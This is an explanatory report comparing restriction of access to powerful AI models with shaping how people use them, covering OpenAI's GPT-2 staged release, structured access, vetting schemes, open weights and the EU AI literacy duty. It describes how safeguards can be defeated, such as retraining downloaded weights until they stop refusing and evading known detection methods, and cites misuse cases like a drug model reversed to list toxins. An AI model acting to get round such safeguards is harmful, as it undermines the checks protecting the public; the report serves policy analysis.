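# Restricting access to powerful AI tools versus shaping how people use them

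## What restricting access and shaping use mean

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, offers its language models (programs that write text and computer code on request) on different terms to different customers. A freelance security tester, for example, may want a model to analyse malware or to sort the serious flaws in a client's software from the trivial ones. The model may refuse some of this work on an ordinary account. To get fewer refusals, the tester needs a paid plan, a physical security key and proof of identity, and OpenAI may still reject the application. The proof includes a government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

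An office worker in Pennsylvania's state government can use ChatGPT on easier terms. She must first finish a course on safe and responsible AI, according to StateScoop's *Pennsylvania expanded generative AI to 3,000 employees, with thousands more in training*. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Timeline of AI Milestones* reports that more than 3,000 state employees had done so by April 2026. InnovateUS, which supplies the training, lists its current two-part introduction to responsible AI at 67 minutes. Her employer already knows who she is, and the course is meant to affect what she types into the tool and what she does with the answer.

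The tester has met an access restriction, which is any measure that limits who may use a tool, such as a ban, a waiting list, vetting or an identity check. The office worker's employer is shaping use. It gives people the tool and tries to influence how they use it through training, rules, reminders, default settings and professional norms. The tester's case is also one of verified access, in which a provider gives more capability to users who prove their identity and purpose and accept conditions. OpenAI calls this "trusted access". The approach borrows from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious activity.

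In practice the two strategies overlap. Pennsylvania's course also restricts access, since staff who skip it do not get the tools. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), which is piloting ChatGPT for staff and students, uses software to check for a record of completed training before it sets up an account. Vetting can also shape use, since the vetted security tester has to accept rules of conduct and test only systems that she owns or has permission to test. But an identity check has to keep some people out to work, whereas a course that everyone passes can still succeed if they behave better afterwards.

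### Malicious and careless users

A malicious user intends harm, such as a criminal who wants help writing ransomware. A careless user causes harm through haste, ignorance or poor judgement, for instance by pasting clients' records into a chatbot that is not approved to store them. We need separate evidence to determine which of the two does more damage and which measures can affect each of them.

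Employers mostly worry about careless users, and they usually rely on an acceptable use policy, a set of written rules on what people may do with a tool. In its *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*, for example, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts makes staff responsible for checking ChatGPT's output before they use it in official work and tells them not to use ChatGPT on their own phones for their jobs. The phone rule is a response to shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval.

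Shadow AI can be a form of displacement, which is the move of blocked users to another tool or channel. An employee who cannot open ChatGPT on an office computer may open it on a phone, and a criminal whom one company turns away may try a competitor. Displacement matters to every argument for restriction because a measure can work perfectly where the provider applies it without reducing total harm.

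### Four points at which an attempt can fail

Suppose someone wants to use a language model to break into a hospital's appointment system. The provider may stop the attempt by restricting access, either by refusing this person an account or by withholding the version of the model that is best at finding security flaws.

If the person does get an account, the model may still refuse to help. Safeguards are technical measures that make a model refuse or block certain requests. By default, they apply to all users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes two kinds of safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and used automated monitors to detect signs of suspicious activity.

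The user's conduct also matters. A professional tester with the same model and skills examines only the systems the hospital has authorised her to test, because her contract and professional norms require it. She is also careful about where she leaves any patient data she finds. Training and rules, if they have any effect, influence this conduct.

The last defense is the hospital itself. If its technicians have already fixed the flaw and keep good backups, the intruder achieves little, even with an excellent model and no scruples. This is resilience, society's ability to withstand what people do with AI. It includes the habits of ordinary citizens as well as the state of computer systems.

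Safeguards and resilience determine how much restricting access and shaping use have to accomplish. If a model could refuse every harmful request and no others, nobody would need to vet its users. The obstacle is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. OpenAI gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might send to repair the software and an intruder to attack it. Refusing the request would stop both, and OpenAI concedes that such restrictions have hindered legitimate work. The reasoning behind verified access is that the sender's identity offers some evidence of intent that the wording of the request does not.

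### Hosted models and downloadable ones

A provider can restrict access to a model only while it controls the computers the model runs on, as it does with a hosted model. Customers reach a hosted model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers over the internet. Requests arrive under an account, so the provider can count them, monitor them for misuse and close the account. It can also change the model for everyone at once. Withdrawing access is routine. In 2026, after finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed enhanced cybersecurity access from the individual accounts affected and told their holders to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

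An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers, so anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The maker can remove the weights from its website but cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. It also cannot see what people ask those copies, or stop people from training them further until they no longer refuse requests.

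A provider can open up a hosted model at any time, but it cannot take back weights once they are published. A leak has the same effect as publication. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before the planned release of the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

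On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening passage, it could continue for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model because it feared people would use it to fabricate news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It released a much smaller model instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway. It also said the public would need to become more sceptical of online text, which is an appeal to resilience.

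Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions one at a time and studied the effects of each before releasing the next, a method it called staged release. OpenAI first counted 117 million parameters in the February model and later 124 million. In May it released a version about three times as large and gave the two largest versions to selected partners in AI research and security. In August it released a model with 774 million parameters and warned that malicious use of it could still change the plan for the last stage, but the plan did not change. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019. In that day's announcement, *GPT-2* (2019), it presented the staged release as a test case for developers of more powerful systems.

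OpenAI therefore meant the restriction to be temporary. One aim, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), was to give researchers time to test for bias and society time to prepare.

It is hard to say whether this achieved anything, because there was only one release and nothing to compare it with. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), cites "minimal evidence of misuse" among the reasons for publishing the largest versions. Perhaps the pauses helped people prepare, or perhaps the model was never much use to propagandists, since by OpenAI's account it needed a few tries to produce a good sample. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that one organisation had decided alone and that this endangered the field's custom of open publication. ACM SIGAI, a professional society's interest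 group on AI, relayed the complaint to its members.

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, a far more capable successor to GPT-2, private and opened an API in June 2020. It did so partly to make money, as it acknowledged, and partly to keep control over how people used the model. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI wrote that it could not predict what people would build, so it felt safer widening access over time than publishing a model "where access cannot be adjusted" once harm came to light. It promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam or radicalisation.

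Would-be users of GPT-3 joined a waiting list. They filled in a form about their background and their reasons for applying, according to Educative's programming tutorial *Accessing the OpenAI API*, and OpenAI admitted developers in batches. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by 22 September 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). Developers who were admitted also needed OpenAI's approval before they could offer the public a product built on GPT-3.

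OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, seventeen months after the API opened, and let developers in supported countries sign up and start immediately. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress on safeguards. Newer versions of the model followed instructions more closely, a free filter helped developers catch abusive content, and the company could monitor for misuse. It still reviewed products before launch. It also published an early acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden content that ranged from hate speech to malware. The list included adult material because OpenAI's system could not yet reliably tell harmful examples from acceptable ones. The announcement contained no figures on misuse, so outsiders could not easily judge how much progress there had been. Even so, OpenAI clearly relaxed its control over who could use GPT-3 as it came to trust its controls on what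 the model produced and what customers did with it.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named and developed a theory of supplying AI through controlled interactions between a system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. Structured access aims to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends the harm, and to stop the user from escaping the limits by altering or copying the system. Shevlane calls the measures that serve the first aim "use controls". For example, a developer who does not want a model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, or could leave the model unchanged and refuse customers who want it for diagnosis. OpenAI similarly sorted customers' purposes for GPT-3. It treated keyword extraction as generally safe, banned spam, and judged tools for writing social media posts case by case.

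Shevlane argues for hosting on the grounds that a model is both information and a tool. Publishing the model file gives away both, while an API lets people use the tool, within limits, without giving them the information. Shevlane considers withholding only part of the information a poor substitute, because no amount of knowledge about a dual-use technology permits only the good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, since its replies were often offensive. Users who found replacement code online could use the chatbot fully, and the rest couldn't use it at all. Shevlane puts GPT-2 in the same category, because its smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and anyone who had the files could modify them.

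Structured access is broader than access restriction. It includes hosted models that anybody may sign up for, because the provider can monitor use, limit the number of requests and ban people who break the rules. When OpenAI abolished its waiting list, it removed a restriction but kept these controls. Shevlane considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. On this view, publishing a model's weights lets everyone use it freely, with nobody having a say in the rules for its use. The answer has some force, though in 2022 it relied largely on institutions that did not yet exist.

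As of late 2026, AI companies sell their strongest models in general and restricted-access versions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, keeps its standard safeguards for ordinary customers but refuses less often for organisations that have passed a stricter review.

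## The case for restricting access

The argument for restricting access starts with the few people who want to cause great harm. Professional norms and courses on responsible AI will not deter them, and a capable model improves their chance of success. If a single success could kill thousands of people, preventing it may be worth more than all the ordinary benefits that everyone else would lose under a restriction. Advocates conclude that providers should limit access to the most dangerous capabilities before anyone uses them to do harm.

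The usual example is a biological weapon. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), which draws on work by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, few if any people both know how to make a bioweapon and want to use one. That protects the public, but a model could remove the protection by teaching would-be attackers what the experts know. Stephen Casper and his co-authors report in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) that AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes now consider a major attack of this kind a credible concern.

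It is less clear how much a model helps. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks down the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, their chance of success, and the severity of the result. Help with planning raises the first two, because it makes more people capable of trying and gives them better plans. It affects severity less, because major barriers to carrying out an attack remain. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, for instance, that a model may help design an experiment without supplying the materials to make a virus.

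*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a 2026 forum post, cites mixed test results. On a virology test, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52%, which put it in the 100th percentile of the human experts tested. In a laboratory trial, however, AI showed signs of helping with particular tasks but made no significant difference to success across the three core tasks together. The post argues that this uncertainty is not reassuring, because models are improving quickly and the possible loss is extremely large.

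### Weighing misuse against legitimate use

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the most careful account of when a restriction is justified. It defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes careless users. It also describes misuse as happening in stages. Someone acquires the necessary capabilities, misuses them and causes harm, and then others respond, for example by prosecuting the culprit. Society can intervene at any stage.

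Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene late. Police mostly find and punish criminals rather than pre-empt them, and a late measure can take account of what a person actually did. An early one is blunter. For example, a rule that stops a model from writing anything about violence also stops it from helping a novelist. Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they express it as the product of two ratios:

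Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

One way to judge a restriction is to divide the harm it prevents by the legitimate value it destroys. A result above 1 favours the restriction, leaving aside the cost of running it.

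Suppose a million people use a model legitimately and each gets $100 of value from it. Ten others are planning attacks, and the model gives each of them an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $10 million and the benefits are $100 million, so the Value Ratio is 0.1. A vetting scheme turns away 80% of the attackers and, by mistake, 2% of everyone else. The people it turns away lose the model entirely, so the Targetedness Ratio is 80 ÷ 2, or 40, and the product of the two ratios is 4. The scheme prevents $8 million of expected harm and destroys $2 million of value. If each attack would cause only $100 million of damage, the product falls to 0.4 and the scheme does more harm than good.

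In this example the scheme turns away 20,000 innocent people to stop eight attackers, and it is still worthwhile at the higher level of damage. Advocates talk so much about catastrophe because, when attackers are this rare, even an accurate check mostly catches innocent people, and only very severe harm can justify it. The framework's weakness is that nobody has good figures to put into it. Anderljung and Hazell judge their own cases qualitatively and list empirical estimates of the tradeoff as a task for future research.

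In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell restate for general readers three conditions for restricting access. Restrictions are most justified when some or all of these hold: the harm from misuse is especially large, other measures work poorly on their own, and the restriction can be targeted. Nuclear weapons clearly meet the first two. They are so difficult to defend against that governments try to keep other countries from acquiring them at all.

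These conditions apply to more than what this report calls access restriction, because Anderljung and Hazell's "capability interventions" also include safeguards, limits on computer hardware, and controls on things other than AI, such as the ingredients of chemical weapons. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), a later version of the paper, keeps the three conditions and adds the example of DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying. Anderljung has not treated restriction as a complete answer. He also worked with Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) on how society adapts to risks from AI, as it has adapted to road accidents and smoking.

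### Exclusion, deterrence and records

An access restriction can exclude a person outright. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers check customers against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under US trade restrictions. These checks can stop only people who are already on a list, so a first-time attacker with a genuine passport and a plausible job would pass.

Such a person may still hesitate, because the provider now knows who is asking. Anderljung and Hazell propose that providers make a model's text traceable to its source when police present a warrant, and expect this to discourage further attempts. Deterrence depends on the fear of being caught, so it probably works better on a fraudster than on a terrorist who expects to die in the attack.

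Restricting access can also give investigators a record of use. If a company offers a drug-design model only through an API, it can log every output and the customer who requested it. Police could use the log to trace an attacker afterwards, or to intervene while the attack is still being planned. Logs also help providers spot patterns of misuse. One persuasive email might be fraud or marketing, but a customer who keeps producing suspicious ones deserves a closer look. Anderljung and Hazell think that judging users on many outputs is fairer to legitimate customers than filtering each output separately. They add that providers should keep some of their detection methods secret, because people can evade methods they know about, as drivers do with speed cameras.

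Logs are useful even if an attacker passed every check. An access scheme that rejects almost nobody can therefore still reduce harm, provided someone reads the logs and acts on them.

Access restrictions stop working once people can download a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, makes this point in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026). If a developer publishes the weights and then sees signs of misuse, it is too late to restrict access, and this is the main argument for acting before harm is seen. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* therefore proposes stricter restrictions on releases that are harder to reverse. *The Closing Window* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. Officials could not verify that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted, so to contain it they would have to control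 the hardware capable of running it, which is substantially harder than restricting training.

### Why delay may be worth having

Few restrictions on a capability last, because the capability gets cheaper to reproduce once someone has achieved it. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for the American research institute RAND, models people as weighing what a capability is worth to them against the cost of acquiring it. In the model, as the cost falls, more people have a reason to acquire the capability, and the gap between demand and the access authorities will tolerate widens.

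Even a temporary restriction gives defenders time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its general spread, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. In cybersecurity this period now seems to be short. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

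Anthropic tried to use such a head start in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for its previous flagship. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, and withheld the model from the public. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks it sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software, since they can repair it before attackers catch up, but he doubts that 50 companies can repair everything that needs it, such as the software in medical devices. He also reports that the security firm Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, so the head start may have been shorter than it looked.

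*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had already proposed this kind of "differential access", which favours defenders. It concedes that any particular level of access is difficult to justify without rigorous models of the threat in each field.

A delay of a few months may be long enough to repair a lot of software, but it is too short to prepare for a pandemic. Amodei worries that capable models could soon help people turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while building a defence would take several years even in the best case. If biological capabilities spread as fast as cyber capabilities have, a short delay will help least against biological weapons, which are the strongest reason to restrict access.

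### From delay to non-proliferation

Some advocates conclude that restrictions must last. They borrow the idea of non-proliferation from nuclear policy, where it means preventing more countries from acquiring the bomb. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang set out an unusually clear version in a 2025 paper, which Toner summarises. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, they want governments to track advanced chips, developers to keep the weights of dangerous models from leaking or being stolen, and models to have safeguards against helping with attacks. The paper deals with rivalry between the great powers separately.

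Toner agrees that AI could make massive attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them and that society cannot yet reliably prevent them. But she rejects permanent non-proliferation because the cost of reaching any given AI capability falls over time. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Controls in that world would become more intrusive and less effective. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

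Toner and advocates of non-proliferation disagree less than they seem to. Toner supports delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities, and she finds that many people who call for non-proliferation, when pressed, want open releases held back by a year or two. They disagree about what to do if that delay is not enough. Supporters of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can fairly argue that resilience may come too late, as Toner admits.

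Calls for stronger limits continued in 2026. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, warned for the UN's disarmament research institute that open-source AI was spreading among malicious groups faster than policy was responding. But people who worry about proliferation do not always support bans. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied that banning American businesses from using such models would not stop terrorists from using them. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo compulsory safety tests before release. He disputes the letter's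 claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and says that testing should settle the question.

### Restricting only narrow capabilities

Critics often object that all knowledge is dual use. Chemistry and programming both help criminals, and a policy of withholding whatever might help them would have no obvious limit. Advocates reply that they want to restrict only a few capabilities, and that these can often be separated from the rest.

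Anderljung and Hazell's best example is MegaSyn, a model that designs molecules for new drugs and normally penalises toxicity. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting and ran the model for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. A provider that kept such a model behind an API could block any molecule above a chosen level of toxicity and exempt approved researchers working on antidotes. Most drug designers would lose little. The restriction would not stop everyone, since the two researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, and Anderljung and Hazell think that checks on companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter more. They still think it is worth reducing the number of people who could make such a list.

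They reach a different conclusion about spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a personalised message to trick someone into revealing secrets. The text may look just like an honest business email, so a model that refused to write it would also refuse many honest customers. They expect protecting the recipients to help most, for example with software that flags suspicious messages.

The advocates' reply is therefore convincing for toxins, where a filter can pick out the dangerous output. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that is good at finding software flaws, because that skill is also part of programming well. Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public instead of removing the dangerous part and releasing the rest, so members of the public with no interest in attacking anyone couldn't use it either.

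## The case for wide access with trained users and shared norms

Opponents of restriction argue that most people mean well and that the everyday harm they cause comes from using AI badly, such as when a civil servant copies an invented fact into a memo. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not approved. She thinks most of them are trying to keep up with their workload rather than evade policy, though she gives no data on motives.

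People learn judgement by practising. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case is likely to check the next one, and a ban prevents that learning. A ban also doesn't keep a capability from attackers for long, because similar models soon appear elsewhere. Opponents of bans conclude that money and effort should go into users, the institutions they work for and the defences that protect everyone else.

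This argument makes two separate claims, that access should be wide and that training and norms work. Someone can favour wide access because restrictions may fail anyway, even if they think courses on responsible AI are useless, and people who believe in the courses can still want to keep the strongest models from most users. The best-known advocates of wide access say much more about defences than about training.

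### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

The fullest argument comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose non-proliferation policies, including requiring licences to build or distribute powerful models and banning open weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that a model often can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as Anderljung and Hazell also say of spear phishing. An attacker might search social media for personal details, choose a target, write the email and then use the stolen password, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. Using a stolen password, however, seems to be. They too would rather protect the recipients, with mail filters, browsers that block malicious sites and training. Their argument counts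 against safeguards more than against access restrictions, because vetting a customer supplies some of the context that the model lacks.

They object that access restrictions are brittle and hard to enforce. Like Toner, they point to falling costs, and they add that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that criminals can ignore a licensing rule. A country that relies on keeping models in a few hands may be poorly prepared when the weights leak. Concentration is also a risk because if thousands of products run on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s.

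Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, and want governments to build early warning systems, encourage software makers to use AI to look for flaws in their software, protect whistleblowers and improve people's understanding of what AI can do and how it fails. They call these "no regret" policies because they help however AI develops. They also recommend pursuing open releases of models, but more cautiously, because such releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

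They also reject the kind of calculation that Anderljung and Hazell propose, which weighs expected harm against lost value. They argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude, because there are no comparable past events and no precise model to base them on. They add that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their argument is a good reason to distrust precise-looking numbers, but a government that declines to restrict a model is also guessing about the chance of catastrophe, on no better basis.

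*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 sequel for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites. The response was to improve defences rather than restrict access to computers. Companies tested their software automatically, repaired it more reliably and paid people who reported flaws. Some testing programs have outperformed people for years, including fuzzers, which bombard software with unexpected inputs until it breaks. Anyone can download these programs, but they mainly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

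The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a fuzzer finds where a program breaks and an expert must still turn that into an attack. Mythos Preview also produced the working attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan make a stronger argument, similar to Toner's, that governments should use the few months of delay that non-proliferation can provide to prepare.

### Adapting to AI that has already spread

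*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what such preparation could include. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. It sorts adaptation measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to when each takes effect.

In the phishing case, avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier. A company can hide its employees' contact details, and courts can punish offenders. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, through anti-phishing training, warnings on suspicious emails, and rules that let only a few people open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage once the attacker is inside. For example, the company can plant false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that the thief can't trust what he has stolen. Training is only one of these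 measures, and it is given to the attacker's targets, who may never use AI themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restriction. They recommend staged release, for example, to give society time to adapt, since it took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. Deliberate effort can help society adapt, and they credit part of the fall in pedestrian deaths to speed limits and road safety campaigns.

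### Openness as help for defenders

Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million downloadable models and so has an interest in the matter, argued for openness in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), its response to Mythos Preview. The company divides security work into finding a flaw, confirming it, coordinating the response and distributing the repair. Many people share this work in an open project, while a closed product depends on one vendor for all of it. Open models also give defenders the same class of tools that attackers can get. A hospital could run an open model on its own computers without sending sensitive data to an outside company.

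Finding software flaws helps only if somebody fixes them. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) points out that the people who repair software often can't keep up with the reports they already receive. It argues that the effort to restrict models diverts money and attention from this work, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's work in 2027. The proposed cut is evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show that access restrictions were the cause.

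The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that restricting a model does not contain its capability. Like Schneier, it cites Aisle's results with public models. It adds that restrictions send users elsewhere. In June 2026, American export controls took two Anthropic models offline worldwide for 18 days. The day after they went down, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that performed almost as well at about a fifth of the price. R Street doesn't report how many customers switched, though those who had lost access had an obvious reason to.

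Hugging Face and R Street argue that defenders with good tools will outpace attackers with the same tools. This argument doesn't rely on the claim that training works, but it becomes less certain as the tools improve. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which is sympathetic to open models, admits that an open model as capable as Mythos is a harder case than the models that prompted earlier alarms.

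### Ways of shaping use

Instruction teaches people what a tool can do, where it fails and what they must not put into it. It has to fit their jobs, and they have to remember it when they need it. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* warns that only asking staff to read a system's instructions may be ineffective. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) recommends general awareness for everyone, training on specific systems for people whose jobs require them, and documented tests of competence for those who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that assesses borrowers. It also notes that the validated tests of AI literacy were built for students and the general public. Employers can easily record who finished a course but will struggle to measure what they understood. People who understand a risk may also still behave as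 before.

Reminders reach people while they are using the tool. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each chatbot exchange to a second model for review. The extension flags problems such as overconfidence, flattery or exposed personal information, and users can ignore the flags. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all reported greater awareness of AI's potential harms, but this did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. A study this small and short could miss a modest effect. Reminders also need to be relevant, since people stop noticing warnings that are vague or constantly repeated. The extension is also a problem for confidential work, because by default the second model belongs to a different company, which also receives the conversation.

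A default setting works even when the user forgets the rules. Hugging Face suggests that organisations decide in advance what an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) may do and which steps need a person's approval. Whoever chooses the settings must understand the risks, and the person approving a step must be able to see what the agent did and why. Otherwise people will approve everything out of habit. Defaults don't protect against an attacker who runs his own copy of a model and chooses the settings himself.

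Acceptable use policies put the rules in writing. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of 30 developers' policies, distinguishes them from model cards, which may list unsuitable uses but have no legal force. An acceptable use policy binds customers through the terms of service or the licence. The developer can enforce it only by noticing violations, which is feasible for a hosted model. Butler advises government agencies to specify in their own policies which tools and data staff may use and who reviews the output, and to back those policies with training and technical controls. She adds that staff need approved tools that are adequate for their work, or enforcement may just make unapproved use even harder to see.

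Licence terms apply similar rules to models that people download. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1% of those used one that forbids particular uses, such as deceiving people or creating malware. Conventional open-source licences, which contain no such limits, covered 61.5%. They describe tools for detecting violations as "severely lacking". Scanning software may find licensed code inside a product but is less able to tell whether someone is using the code for a forbidden purpose. McDuff and colleagues suggest public complaint systems and hidden marks to help trace a model's output. Until such tools work, these licences will mostly restrain people who are willing to comply.

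Professional codes and peer pressure depend on colleagues noticing misconduct. A security tester who attacks systems outside the agreed limits can lose the clients and trust that their career depends on. An office worker alone with a chatbot feels much less of this pressure because nobody sees what she types. An anonymous criminal may belong to a group whose norms favour such attacks.

Sanctions strengthen the other measures if offenders expect to be caught. A provider's simplest sanction is to close the offender's account, which Bernardi and colleagues class as a control on who has access to AI. So even a provider that lets everyone in needs some access restriction to enforce its rules.

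### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has made AI literacy a legal obligation since 2 February 2025 for providers of AI systems and for "deployers", the organisations that use them. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate the systems for them.

Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that a November 2025 proposal in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, would have replaced the AI literacy duty with mere encouragement. The Council, which represents national governments, also wanted a voluntary version, while the European Parliament wanted a more prescriptive one. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the compromise as a binding "obligation of means", which requires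 effort but not a particular result. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

The amendment weakened the duty but kept it binding, and organisations have a lot of freedom in how they comply. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that the law requires no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It advises organisations to keep records of what they do, because a lack of AI literacy that leads to harm could count as a breach of their duty of care. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* gives 3 August 2026 as the planned start of national enforcement. That is a week after the wording changed, so evidence of its effects has had little time to appear.

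Interface calls this the first binding AI literacy duty to cover a whole economy. It opposes certificates for now because, without a validated test, they could encourage box-ticking. The duty itself could do the same, since an organisation might satisfy it with a suitable course that changes nobody's behaviour. The duty also does not cover private use, because the Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes personal, non-professional activity. A clerk's employer must therefore support her AI literacy for work, but no one has to support it for her chatbot use at home.

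### Malicious users

Norms do not stop people who intend to break them. Advocates of wide access reply that technical defences and the police should deal with malicious users.

To prevent biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan want better DNA synthesis screening and tracking of dangerous materials. They also want trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI to find gaps in these controls. The controls help whichever model an attacker uses, but they also limit who can obtain dangerous materials. Kapoor and Narayanan accept such limits on laboratory supplies but would reject them for AI models, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

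Police work can reduce cybercrime without ending it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes Operation Endgame, a campaign by police forces from several countries. In June 2026 they announced that they had taken down 106 servers and domains behind SocGholish, a network that spread malware disguised as software updates. Dutch police also cleaned 14,971 infected websites. Some of the campaign's earlier targets had recovered. Bumblebee, a malware service that police disrupted in May 2024, was back by October. The raids still forced criminals to spend time rebuilding and made them trust one another less. Repeated disruption is a reasonable way to deal with ransomware gangs, whose attacks continue for years, but it offers much less protection against somebody who needs to release a virus only once.

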